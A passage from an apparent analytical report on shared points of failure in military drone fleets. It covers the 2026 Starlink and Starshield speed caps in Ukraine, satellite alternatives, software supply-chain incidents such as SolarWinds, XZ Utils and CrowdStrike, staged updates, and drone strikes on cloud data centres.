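At Ukraine's request, SpaceX limited terminals in the area to a travel speed of about 75 km/h. This limit would not affect soldiers in a trench, but most winged attack drones fly faster. SpaceX then restricted service to terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities.

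Starlink data traffic in Ukraine dropped by 75 per cent after the block, according to Militarnyi. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* (2026) describes Russian forces scrambling to fill "massive" gaps in their communications. The block also cut off some Ukrainian units whose terminals were not yet on the list, so the 75 per cent drop does not measure Russian use exactly. Many of those terminals had come from volunteers, so the army probably had no complete record of them.

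The speed limit also affected Ukraine's own drones. The special accounts exempted them but created a new single point of failure, because every Ukrainian drone that needed to fly faster than about 70 km/h over Starlink now depended on the same exemption.

### Ten days in October

Ukraine gained access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, in late 2024. *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026) reports that Ukraine has this access through an agreement with the US government and uses it to control reconnaissance drones and interceptors. Interceptors are small, fast drones that ram incoming ones.

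The connection losses began on the night of 13–14 October. Serhii Sternenko, an activist and former adviser to the defence ministry, reported in the morning that drones were losing contact above 160 km/h, and later that some were losing it at 60 to 70 km/h. The 7th Air Assault Corps, fighting near Huliaipole in the south-east, described interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at 110–120 km/h, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). Militarnyi reports that drones lost contact at speeds ranging from 72 to 161 km/h across different units and types of drone.

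At 115 km/h, a drone travels between 320 and 640 metres during an interruption of that length. The corps' drones stayed in the air but were harder to control. Drones using ArduPilot's five-second default timeout would have begun their lost-link behaviour, and some might have turned for home. The pilots could keep the connection by flying more slowly, but the corps said this made the drones easier to shoot down. One of its units cancelled some of that day's missions. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Volodymyr Zelensky on defence technology, said the armed forces had received no warning.

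The lowest of these speeds are close to the limit for ordinary accounts, which would fit with some military accounts having lost their exemption. The highest match a separate limit of 160 km/h (100 mph) that a person in the defence ministry described the next day. The rule may have changed during the 14th, or the network may have applied different rules to different accounts. A software fault could also produce such a wide range of speeds, and Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a charity that supplies Ukrainian units, told Militarnyi that he did not rule one out.

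By the evening of the 14th, some terminals had begun to work normally again, and on the 15th drones could fly at up to 160 km/h without losing contact. This helped slower drones but not the interceptors. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the 17th that Ukrainian drones were still losing the service above 161 km/h.

On 22 October, President Donald Trump said the service was running at full speed again. The same day, a senior European official said nothing had changed and the cap was still about 160 km/h, according to ABC News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026). Full speed returned on the night of 23–24 October. Zelensky announced that both Starlink and Starshield were back to their speeds from before the restrictions, according to AAP's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* (2026).

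### The cap returns in November

On 12 November, Zelensky said that units were again recording "significant disruptions", this time along the whole front line and over occupied territory. He called them systematic speed restrictions, not random errors. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the problem affected 10 per cent of missions on the first day, 50 per cent on the second and 100 per cent on the third. Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said Starshield shut down when a drone exceeded 100 miles per hour.

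The official did not say how many missions there were, and the 100 per cent probably refers to those that needed fast drones, since a slower drone would have stayed below the cap. The gradual increase is also odd if someone simply switched the rule on. The provider may have applied it to one group of accounts after another, but a spreading fault is also possible.

SpaceX replied, "There has been no change", according to *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026). On the 13th, Zelensky told reporters that the company had denied any restriction and blamed "some kind of technical issue", but that Ukraine did not believe this. Three days later, two Ukrainian soldiers confirmed that the limits were still in force, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). On 24 November, Zelensky said SpaceX was still limiting the terminals, according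 to *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (NV, 2026).

| Date | State of the service | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Contact lost at 72–161 km/h | Several Ukrainian units |
| 15 October | Working at up to 160 km/h | A person in Ukraine's defence ministry |
| 22 October | Full speed, or still capped | Trump; a European official |
| 24 October | Full speed | Zelensky |
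| 10–12 November | Growing share of missions failing | A Ukrainian official |
| 12 November | No change | SpaceX |
| 16 November | Still capped | Two Ukrainian soldiers |
| 24 November | Still limited over occupied territory | Zelensky |

Most of these accounts are consistent with the cap ending on 24 October and a second one beginning around 10 November. Trump's announcement on the 22nd was probably premature, and a day later he said he would get any remaining problems "straightened out". Zelensky had little reason to announce a restoration that had not happened, although Cook's article could suggest that a single cap had lasted for more than a month. Only SpaceX's statement does not fit. The company may have meant that it had made no new rule itself, in which case someone else could still have made one.

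### What the cap did to interceptors

According to Cook, the October cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, which implies that they had been flying at about 320 km/h. Russia's propeller-driven Shahed attack drones cruise at roughly 185 km/h. An interceptor that starts five kilometres behind a Shahed catches it in a little over two minutes at 320 km/h, but at 160 km/h it falls another 25 km behind every hour.

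Russia's newer jet-powered drones are even faster, reaching up to 600 km/h according to Katola, so an interceptor usually has to meet them from the front. The interceptor's speed then determines how large an area one launch site can protect. With three minutes' warning, an interceptor can reach a point 16 km away at 320 km/h but only 8 km away at 160 km/h. Halving the distance cuts the area by three quarters, so Ukraine would need about four times as many launch sites to cover the same territory.

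Zelensky said that jet-powered drones were getting through to electrical substations because of the cap. It probably contributed, but Russia was also launching more of these drones. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 in November, twelve times as many as in August. Some would have reached their targets even with fast interceptors. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, expected the cap to put "significantly more strain" on fighter aircraft and portable missiles.

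Not every Ukrainian commander described a military crisis. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, said in October that the Starlink changes had affected operations only briefly and had done more harm to civilians. Both accounts are plausible, because ground troops use Starlink mainly to communicate, which they can do while standing still. The cap mattered most for air defence and therefore for the power grid it protects, which the armed forces also need.

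### Who gave the order

*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, gives the most detailed account. Two US officials and a Western official said that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed, and that the order came from inside the White House. They did not name who made the decision or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said separately that Washington had told Kyiv it was a White House decision.

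A senior US official said the president had never made such a request. The White House did not say whether anyone else there had, and called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the administration was involved. Rubio suggested that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, might have been. The Telegraph reported that Musk had started the restrictions himself, according to NV.

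Musk's statements changed in emphasis. On 15 October he wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit on its speed or use was a matter for the US military or the president. After full speed returned on 24 October, he accused Ukraine of using Starlink for offensive strikes, in breach of the terms of service, and wrote, "That loophole was closed last week." *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) contrasted this with the ten days in which Musk had blamed Washington.

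The later post was only a partial admission, though several headlines treated it as a full one. Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* reports that Musk accepted responsibility for slowing Starlink but maintained that the government controlled Starshield. Ukraine's fast drones mostly used Starshield, so the post does not explain why they lost contact. Beskrestnov also disputed the accusation, saying that Ukraine was "physically unable" to use Starlink for medium- and long-range attack drones.

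The two services share satellites, which makes it harder to distinguish who sets a limit from who applies it. A government may be entitled to set the rules for Starshield, but SpaceX's engineers or software probably have to apply them. The Reuters account is therefore compatible with Musk having played a role. Kullab (2026) reports in *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter* that Zelensky said in November that the restrictions appeared to come from SpaceX, although Rubio had earlier assured him that Starshield was more under US government control.

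The motive is also disputed. Before the October cap, Washington had been pressing Ukraine to stop its attacks on Russian oil refineries, and Trump blamed those attacks for high fuel prices. The November cap began around the time of US talks with Russia, and senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that they saw the cap as pressure on Kyiv. The timing gives some support to this view but does not prove it. Lyukov, who suspected a link with the refineries in October, pointed out that Starshield does not work over Russia and so played no part in those attacks. Cutting the service therefore could not stop the attacks, although it could punish Ukraine for them.

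Two US senators, Thom Tillis and Richard Blumenthal, announced inquiries in October, and Tillis planned to refer the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general, who could probably establish whether the Pentagon received an order. No record of such an order has been published, but the evidence that the White House was involved in October is fairly strong. It is much less clear who was responsible for the November cap.

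Politics can be a shared cause of failure. Kyiv said that during the October restrictions it also went several days without American intelligence on incoming ballistic missiles. The United States denied withholding any. One government can withdraw both satellite links and missile warnings in the same week, even though they have little equipment in common and an engineer might treat them as independent.

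### What the Pentagon pays to connect its attack drones

The US armed forces have also had a dispute with SpaceX, over money. LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, costs about $35,000, and some versions carry a small satellite terminal so that operators can redirect them in flight. The United States first used it in combat in its strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026.

Within weeks, SpaceX executives told the Pentagon that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000, according to a Reuters investigation that TWZ summarised in May. SpaceX argued that a flying drone belonged in its aviation tier, not the cheaper tier for land vehicles. Pentagon officials replied that the higher price was a monthly fee meant for aircraft, while LUCAS used the connection for minutes or hours. The Pentagon, which was stepping up its strikes at the time, agreed to pay.

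Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the claims were "simply not based in reality". He did not give different prices, and an official who answered TWZ's questions earlier that day did not address the figures directly. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and Pentagon documents it said it had reviewed. Its account seems more likely to be right than Parnell's general denial, although the exact terms remain uncertain.

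At the reported prices, a connected drone's cost rises from $40,000 to $60,000, still far below the $2 million or more for a Tomahawk cruise missile. But LUCAS is meant for use in large numbers, and the increase adds $20 million for every thousand drones.

TWZ suggests that only some drones in a group need terminals, because those drones can relay messages to the rest by short-range radio. If four drones out of 24 had terminals, the connection fees would fall from $600,000 to $100,000. However, this would introduce a new common-mode failure, since an enemy who shot down those four would cut off the other 20. LUCAS can also fly to fixed coordinates without a satellite link, but its operators then cannot redirect it.

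As far as is publicly known, the dispute did not interrupt service. TWZ notes that nobody outside the negotiations knows what SpaceX would have done if the Pentagon had refused, or what protection US contracts give against sudden disconnection. Musk had written on 1 March that using commercial Starlink terminals in weapons broke the terms of service and that the company shut down such use when it found it. A military customer negotiating over price during a war would have had good reason to take this seriously.

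### Which other networks could replace it

Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, quoted one ally's response to the October cap, "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." Germany funds Ukraine's Starshield contract, which runs until April 2027, according to a journalist cited by Militarnyi, yet neither country could lift the cap.

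A replacement for Starlink has to carry enough data, fit on the machine and be available soon enough to be useful. It should also not be vulnerable to the things that could stop Starlink. The table gives approximate figures, some of them from the networks' own plans.

| Network | Size | Terminal | Readiness | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink and Starshield | About 10,000 satellites | Smallest model about 30 × 26 cm, just over 1 kg | In service | SpaceX and, for Starshield, the US government |
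| OneWeb | About 650 satellites | Usually several kilograms | In service | Eutelsat, a French company |
| Amazon Leo | More than 3,000 satellites planned | Smallest model about 18 cm square | Still launching its satellites | Amazon, an American company |
| IRIS² | About 290 satellites planned | Not yet available | Around 2030 | European Union |

OneWeb is the most practical second network for a drone boat today. It has about a fifteenth as many satellites as SpaceX, and TWZ describes both OneWeb and Amazon Leo as more limited in scale and scope. But a boat can manage without live video if it has to, and it can easily carry a terminal weighing several kilograms. A small interceptor drone can't carry such a terminal and needs live video to hit its target, so a chain of ground radios or a relay drone is a more realistic backup over short distances.

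Amazon Leo's small terminal would suit drones better once the network is complete. The network would also protect a fleet against a fault in SpaceX's software or a dispute with the company. An ally worried about the White House would gain less from it, because Amazon is also subject to American law and political pressure. IRIS² would remove that problem, but not for several years.

Launches are another shared dependency. Eutelsat had booked 32 replacement satellites for OneWeb on a SpaceX rocket due to fly on 30 November, and Amazon had 40 satellites waiting for Vulcan, a rocket built by SpaceX's American competitor ULA, according to headlines published alongside SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). If SpaceX refused to launch for Eutelsat, OneWeb's existing satellites would keep working, and the network would shrink only as they wore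 out. That would give its owners time to find another rocket, although there may be few to choose from.

National projects can also involve American companies. The same SatNews page reports that Britain's defence ministry had recommended the American company Lockheed Martin over Airbus for a £2.4 billion contract on Skynet, its military satellite system. Buying satellites from an American company is much less risky than renting a service from one, provided that British staff operate the satellites and control the list of users.

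Ukraine cannot wait for most of these networks. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reported in December that Ukrainian forces were already finding other methods. Some units had prepared for this. A drone battalion of the 59th Brigade told Militarnyi, "We all knew that sooner or later this day would come," and described the October situation as complex but under control.

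### The case for letting the provider keep control

The power to cut off a terminal has clear military uses. Early in 2026, cutting off terminals achieved something across the whole front that Ukraine's jammers had not managed. A force that loses drones over enemy territory also loses the terminals on them. In March, local people in Iraq recovered a nearly intact LUCAS with its terminal. An enemy might have been able to use that terminal if there had been no way to block it.

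A company can also reasonably refuse to let a civilian service guide weapons. If it allows this, an enemy may treat its satellites and ground stations as military targets, and millions of civilian customers could lose their connection. Vice President JD Vance said it was understandable that Musk did not want to get in the middle of a war between two states without direction from the US government. Musk has defended SpaceX's record, writing that it had done more for Ukraine's defence than any other private company and that the front would "collapse immediately" without Starlink.

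That last claim is probably exaggerated, but to the extent it is true, it is also an argument against leaving such decisions to one company. The rule on weapons has also been hard for customers to rely on. Ukraine's first known attack boat carried a visible Starlink antenna in 2022, four years before Musk announced that SpaceX had closed the loophole. An army that builds its equipment around a use the provider has tolerated can lose that use at any time.

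A contract could remove some of the danger of control while keeping most of its benefits. It could name the officials who may order a restriction, require notice and a written reason, and exempt drones already in flight. The customer could keep its own list of lost terminals and ask the provider to block only those. The Pentagon has the money and legal power to demand such terms. Ukraine gets its service through another government, so a contract would protect it only as long as that government wanted to honour it.

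## Shared software and update channels

A drone boat that loses its satellite link can sometimes finish its task using its onboard software, but every boat running the same version has the same software faults. Civilian programmers write much of this code, and one update can change a whole fleet within minutes.

### How code reaches a drone

Most programs are built on libraries, which are ready-made code for routine work such as compressing files or encrypting messages. Many libraries are open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse them, and a few volunteers maintain some of the most widely used ones. The next layer of shared software is the autopilot. PX4 is the main open-source alternative to ArduPilot, and *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts their combined code at more than six million lines.

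The drone's maker adds its own code. Its build system, usually a group of automated servers, turns all the code into a file that the drone can run, and the maker signs this file with a secret key. An update server distributes the signed file, and the operator's ground station, the computer that plans routes and sends commands, often loads it onto the drone. The drone checks the signature before installing the file, which makes it hard for an outsider to substitute a different one.

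| Step | What one fault could reach |
|---|---|
| Open-source library | Products from many makers, including ground stations and servers |
| Autopilot | Every drone with the affected version, whatever its brand |
| Maker's build system | Everything the maker builds until someone finds the fault |
| Signing key | Every machine that trusts the key |
| Update server | Every machine that fetches the update before the maker withdraws it |
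| Ground station | The drones that this station commands or updates |

A fault in a shared library can reach the most machines, but it spreads slowly because each maker adopts new versions on its own schedule. A bad update sent from a server affects fewer machines but can reach all of them before anyone notices the problem.

Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler argued in *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2021) that many military systems contain the same foreign chips and code as commercial ones, and so share their weaknesses.

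### The F-22s at the date line

The clearest military example of a latent bug, one that goes unnoticed until some condition triggers it, involved crewed aircraft. In February 2007, US Air Force F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. As they crossed the International Date Line, their navigation systems failed and the pilots had trouble communicating. Several pilots restarted their computers without success, and the jets followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii.

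Accounts differ on the number of aircraft. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) gives six, based on an Air Force colonel's account. FlightGlobal reported that 12 turned back, which was the whole deployment according to Cole (2007), in *Software issues force Raptors to turn back*. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, give eight. Six is probably the best figure for the jets whose systems failed, because it comes from the Air Force's later and more detailed account. The Air Force's own article, Johnson (2007), *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, does not settle the number because it gives only the ten jets that reached Japan a week later.

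It is also uncertain how much each jet lost. In a CNN transcript in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, said the jets had lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications, and could have been in serious trouble in bad weather. Shepperd was commenting from a studio, and he overstated the failure when he said at one point that the jets had no communications at all, since one pilot contacted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, during the flight.

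Roughly 87 jets needed the correction, so the bug had been present across the fleet. The squadron's earlier deployment to Alaska would not have exposed it, because the flight from its base in Virginia does not cross the date line. Restarting the computers could not help because it reloaded the same program. Engineers found the error within hours and corrected it within days, which suggests it was easy to fix once they knew about it.

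Sending one jet ahead would have revealed the bug, and only one flight would have been aborted. A navy could likewise send one drone boat first whenever a fleet enters a new region or begins a much longer mission than before.

### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty update can disable machines that were working a minute earlier. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, makes a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a new data file that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it, and many crashed again at every restart. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, according to Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. The file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

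CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the fault to a new file that required the program to check a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. The missing value dated from a software release in February. Tests did not catch the problem because the test files accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never tried to read it. The first files that customers received were harmless for the same reason.

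The program therefore had a latent bug, as the F-22 did, and the update triggered it. The update file contained settings, not program code, and CrowdStrike did not release such files in stages at the time. Drones receive similar files, such as maps, no-fly zones and descriptions of enemy radar signals. A maker that tests each new version of its program thoroughly could still disable a fleet with a data file it checks less carefully.

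Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed, because many could not run long enough to download a replacement. Technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99 per cent of the affected company's Windows installations were back online after ten days.

The CrowdStrike outage mainly affected civilian systems. The Pentagon is a CrowdStrike customer, but General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that its operations had seen no major problems, according to Breaking Defense (2024). DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage* reported that the Navy, the Marine Corps and US Transportation Command had no interruptions. One defence health agency was unaffected because it did not use the software.

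### Compromised suppliers

An attacker who breaks into a software supplier can reach its customers through its normal update channel. SolarWinds sells Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and added a backdoor to genuine Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June 2020. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), the added code did nothing for about two weeks after installation, which helped it avoid detection. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November.

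SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the attackers broke into fewer than 100. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims. The supplier was civilian and the main purpose was espionage, so this was not an attack on military machines. But GAO notes that the attackers could have used the same access to do far more damage.

The compromise reached all 18,000 customers, and the attackers chose to exploit only 100 of them. In a war, attackers with the same kind of access to a drone fleet could disable every drone at the same time.

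The attacker became the supplier of XZ Utils, a small open-source compression library. Nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two common versions of the Linux operating system, use the library, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes how someone joined the project in October 2021 and won the trust of its single overstretched maintainer by doing useful work. Early in 2024, this person added a backdoor that would have given the attackers access to many Linux servers.

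Part of the tampering was only in the release packages and not in the public code, so even a volunteer who reviewed that code carefully could have missed it. A Microsoft developer discovered the backdoor on 28 March 2024, partly by luck, while investigating why logins were using so much processing power. This was early enough to prevent widespread harm. The case was civilian, and no damage to military drones seems to have come to light, but Linux runs on many drones' onboard computers and on the servers that support them.

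### The F-35's logistics software

A manufacturer can also restrict a fleet whose onboard software works if the aircraft depend on the manufacturer's support system. The best-known case is the F-35, a crewed Lockheed Martin fighter whose logistics software, ALIS, tracks parts, schedules maintenance and helps prepare missions. The Pentagon has been replacing ALIS with a newer system, ODIN.

In 2016 congressional auditors warned that data from the entire US F-35 fleet passed through one central entry point and one main operating unit in ALIS, the aircraft's logistics system. Neither had a backup, and the auditors concluded that losing either could take the whole fleet offline. In 2020 they reported that wrong or missing electronic records sometimes led ALIS to mark aircraft as unfit to fly when maintenance staff knew they were safe. Staff found ways around this, but one Air Force unit estimated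 that the extra work took more than 45,000 hours a year.

The claim that the United States has a "kill switch" to disable allies' F-35s remotely has much less support. European politicians and commentators raised it early in 2025, when they were beginning to doubt American commitments, and the F-35 programme office denied it that March. No public evidence of such a switch seems to have emerged since. The denial does not fully settle the question, because it comes from the seller and most customers cannot inspect all the code.

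A government could ground an ally's F-35s without a kill switch by withholding spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft's sensors recognise enemy radars. Those files come largely from laboratories in the United States. The jets would still fly at first, but fewer would be available each month, and their threat data would go out of date. Buyers of foreign drones face much the same risk, although a cheap drone with an open-source autopilot may be easier to maintain without its maker.

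### Flaws found in drone autopilots in 2026

On 31 March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of a serious flaw in the PX4 autopilot software. Anyone with access to a drone's command interface could use the flaw to take over the flight computer. CISA's *PX4 Autopilot* (2026) states that the software is used worldwide and lists the defence industry among the sectors concerned. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, records no known exploitation at the time.

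The remedy is message signing, which makes the drone reject commands without a valid signature. PX4 supports signing but leaves it off by default. The flaw therefore exposed only those PX4 drones whose owners had left signing off and whose command link an attacker could reach. A fleet set up from a single template would probably be either entirely exposed or entirely protected.

GCVE, an online vulnerability database, lists 43 entries for PX4, including one from 29 September 2026, though some may be duplicates. In October, Liang and colleagues reported 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot. A team of AI agents found the flaws, and the researchers confirmed them by hand. Some can interrupt a mission or let a drone enter a restricted zone. The agents tested the software in simulators, and many of the flaws probably need an unusual series of commands, so the count is weak evidence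 of how easily an enemy could stop a fleet.

Such counts also depend on how hard people look for defects. Regular scans of ArduPilot found 889 defects over the four years to 2019, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). A manufacturer's private autopilot may well have as many, but outsiders cannot count them. The October result is worrying mainly because an opponent can use the same method, running AI agents on the same public code, which leaves fleet owners less time to install each fix.

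### What each defence would have caught

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists all the components in a product, with their versions. When a library is found to be unsafe, a fleet owner with accurate SBOMs can find the affected machines in minutes, without asking every supplier. But an SBOM does not show whether a component is safe. One made in March 2024 would have listed the compromised version of XZ Utils as an ordinary, up-to-date library.

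A reproducible build lets independent people compile the same source code and get exactly the same file as the maker. If the files differ, something may have changed on the maker's build system. Comparing the files could have exposed the SolarWinds tampering. It would have been less useful against the XZ backdoor, because everyone who started from the official release package would have reproduced the backdoor. To find it, they would have had to compare the package with the public code, and Przymus and Durieux point out that small differences between the two are normal.

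A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The SolarWinds updates had valid signatures because the attackers had altered the files before the company signed them. The KA-SAT attackers likewise sent their commands through the network's own management system.

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a few machines first and watches them before sending it to the rest. Rollback means returning a machine to its previous software version. The safest arrangement keeps the old version in a separate part of memory and starts it automatically if the new one fails, because a machine may be unable to download a repair if its software does not start. But rollback brings back the old version's security flaws, so designers have to prevent an attacker from forcing it.

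| Defence | F-22 | CrowdStrike | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM | No help | Identifies exposed machines | Identifies exposed machines | Identifies exposed machines |
| Reproducible build | No help | No help | Could reveal the tampering | Only with a check against the public code |
| Signed updates | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Staged release | Helps if one jet crosses first | Limits the damage to a few machines | Unlikely to help, as the code lay dormant | Unlikely to help |
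| Automatic rollback | Unlikely to help | Restores machines that fail to start | No help before discovery | No help before discovery |

Signed updates do badly in the table because none of the four cases involved an outsider sending a false update, which would be the easiest attack if updates were unsigned.

The two supplier attacks are the hardest to stop. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes having several people review each component, using automated checks to confirm where it came from, and recording every signature in a public log. These measures would make a single corrupt maintainer less dangerous, but someone has to pay the reviewers, and XZ Utils was vulnerable partly because it had no paid reviewers.

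### Patching fast and patching in stages

Delays in updating software can be deadly. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept it. The Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, recounts that specialists knew of the error and had already written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

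This is a reason to install corrections everywhere at once, but the CrowdStrike outage is a reason to stagger them. A rough calculation can help a fleet owner choose. Suppose a navy has 200 identical drone boats and an update that closes a security flaw. The update has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, in which case it immediately disables every boat that installs it. If all the boats install it together, the expected loss is 0.01 × 200 = 2 boats.

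In a staged release, the update goes first to two boats, then to 18 more and finally to the other 180. A bad update disables only the first two, so the expected loss falls from 2 boats to 0.02.

But boats waiting for the patch still have the flaw. If the navy waits one day after the first stage and two days after the second, the total exposure is 198 × 1 + 180 × 2 = 558 boat-days. Let h be the chance per day that an enemy uses the flaw to disable every unpatched boat. The expected loss from waiting is about 558h, so staging is better if this is less than 1.98, that is, if h is below about 0.35 per cent.

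| Waits after the first and second stages | Exposure in boat-days | Boats a bad update disables | Daily attack risk above which updating all at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all at once | 0 | 200 | Not applicable |
| 2 hours and 4 hours | 46.5 | 2 | 4.3 per cent |
| 1 day and 2 days | 558 | 2 | 0.35 per cent |
| 3 days and 7 days | 1,854 | 2 | 0.11 per cent |

All these inputs are illustrative, and h is the hardest to estimate because the enemy chooses when to attack. It is also likely to rise once the update is released, since an opponent who gets a copy can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. Still, the table supports short waits. Updates that crash machines at once can be detected within minutes, so even an urgent correction can usually run on two boats for a few hours before the others receive it.

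Longer waits between stages give crews time to catch slower faults. Suppose a bad update makes each boat fail after five days of running. On the schedule with waits of one and two days, all 200 boats have the update by day 3. The first two fail on day 5 and the last 180 would fail on day 8, so crews have three days to restart those boats or restore the old version. If all the boats had installed the update together, they would have failed together on day 5. Staging gives no such warning if a calendar date triggers the fault, because every boat with the update then fails at the same time.

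The first boats to get an update should include every hardware variant, and preferably some boats that are doing real work. If a fault affects only the 5 per cent of boats with a certain radio, 20 boats picked at random will include none of them about 36 per cent of the time. Boats on long missions may have to wait until they return to get the update, so the navy needs to check that the old and new versions can work together. It may also be able to reduce the exposure in the meantime, for example by switching on message signing.

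After its outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new files to successively larger groups of machines, with time to observe each group. It withdraws a file if problems appear. Customers can also decide when and where to install new files.

### What the US military requires

American rules focus on where software comes from and how suppliers protect their networks. A law passed in 2019 bars the Pentagon, with limited exceptions, from buying or operating drones that are made in China or that use Chinese operating software or critical parts such as flight controllers and radios. The ban removes one possible source of deliberate tampering, but it doesn't address ordinary bugs in American products or international open-source projects.

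The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme sets security standards for defence contractors that handle sensitive information. The Pentagon began writing it into new contracts in November 2025 and is phasing it in over three years. It mainly protects information on the contractors' networks, so a certified company can still ship a faulty update.

SBOM rules are less uniform. GAO notes that the SolarWinds attack helped prompt a 2021 executive order on software security. The White House later required suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, but in January 2026 it withdrew that government-wide requirement and left each agency to set its own. An Army policy adopted in August 2024 calls for SBOMs in most new software contracts. The Pentagon's Software Fast Track initiative, which began in 2025, uses SBOMs and outside assessments to approve software more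 quickly.

Rules help only if contracts include them. Schneier and Wheeler cite a 2021 audit in which three of the five weapons programmes examined had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. None of the rules described here requires a drone maker to release updates in stages or to keep a working older version on board. A navy can negotiate for both, and for the right to delay an update while its own crews test it on a few boats.

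## Cloud data centres and shared AI models

A navy can try a software update on a few boats before installing it on the rest. It has much less control over cloud data centres, whose owners rent computing to thousands of customers, and over the AI models that suppliers run there.

### What runs on board and what runs ashore

Designers put a function on board if it has to react within a fraction of a second or keep working without a link. They usually put it ashore if it needs large computers or data from many boats at once. The split varies between fleets, and the table gives a typical one.

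| Function | Usual place | Effect of losing the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and collision avoidance | On board | None at first |
| Recognising objects in live video | On board, often with a check by people or larger models ashore | Boats lose the check |
| Mission planning | Ashore, before departure | Boats at sea keep their old plan, and new missions wait |
| Fleet coordination | Ashore or in a control station | Boats may search one area twice and miss another |
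| Analysis of recorded footage | Ashore, after return | A growing backlog |
| Model training | Ashore | Models go out of date |

Data volume also affects the choice. The 17 terabytes of footage from the Corsair trial would take about 52 days to send through one 30 Mbps satellite terminal, or more than six days with a terminal on each boat. A boat therefore has to pick out the important pictures itself and store the rest until it returns.

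By 2023, the US Navy had a network of drone boats around the Gulf that carried cameras and could send images and data through the cloud, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy's Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability*. Ocean News' *Digital Horizon* describes an exercise in Bahrain where software combined the feeds from many craft on one screen so that one operator could control several of them. One of the linked boats was off Western Australia.

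Some functions can run either in the cloud or on computers close to the user. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that it and the contractor GDIT demonstrated AI predictions of drone threats in both places, though this is a supplier's account of its own product. The arrangement is useful because the local copy can take over if the cloud fails.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate sites meant to back each other up. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a site in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes.

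AWS first reported that "objects" had hit a data centre at about 4.30 pm UAE time, causing sparks and fire. Firefighters then shut off the mains power and the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had exploded near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places.

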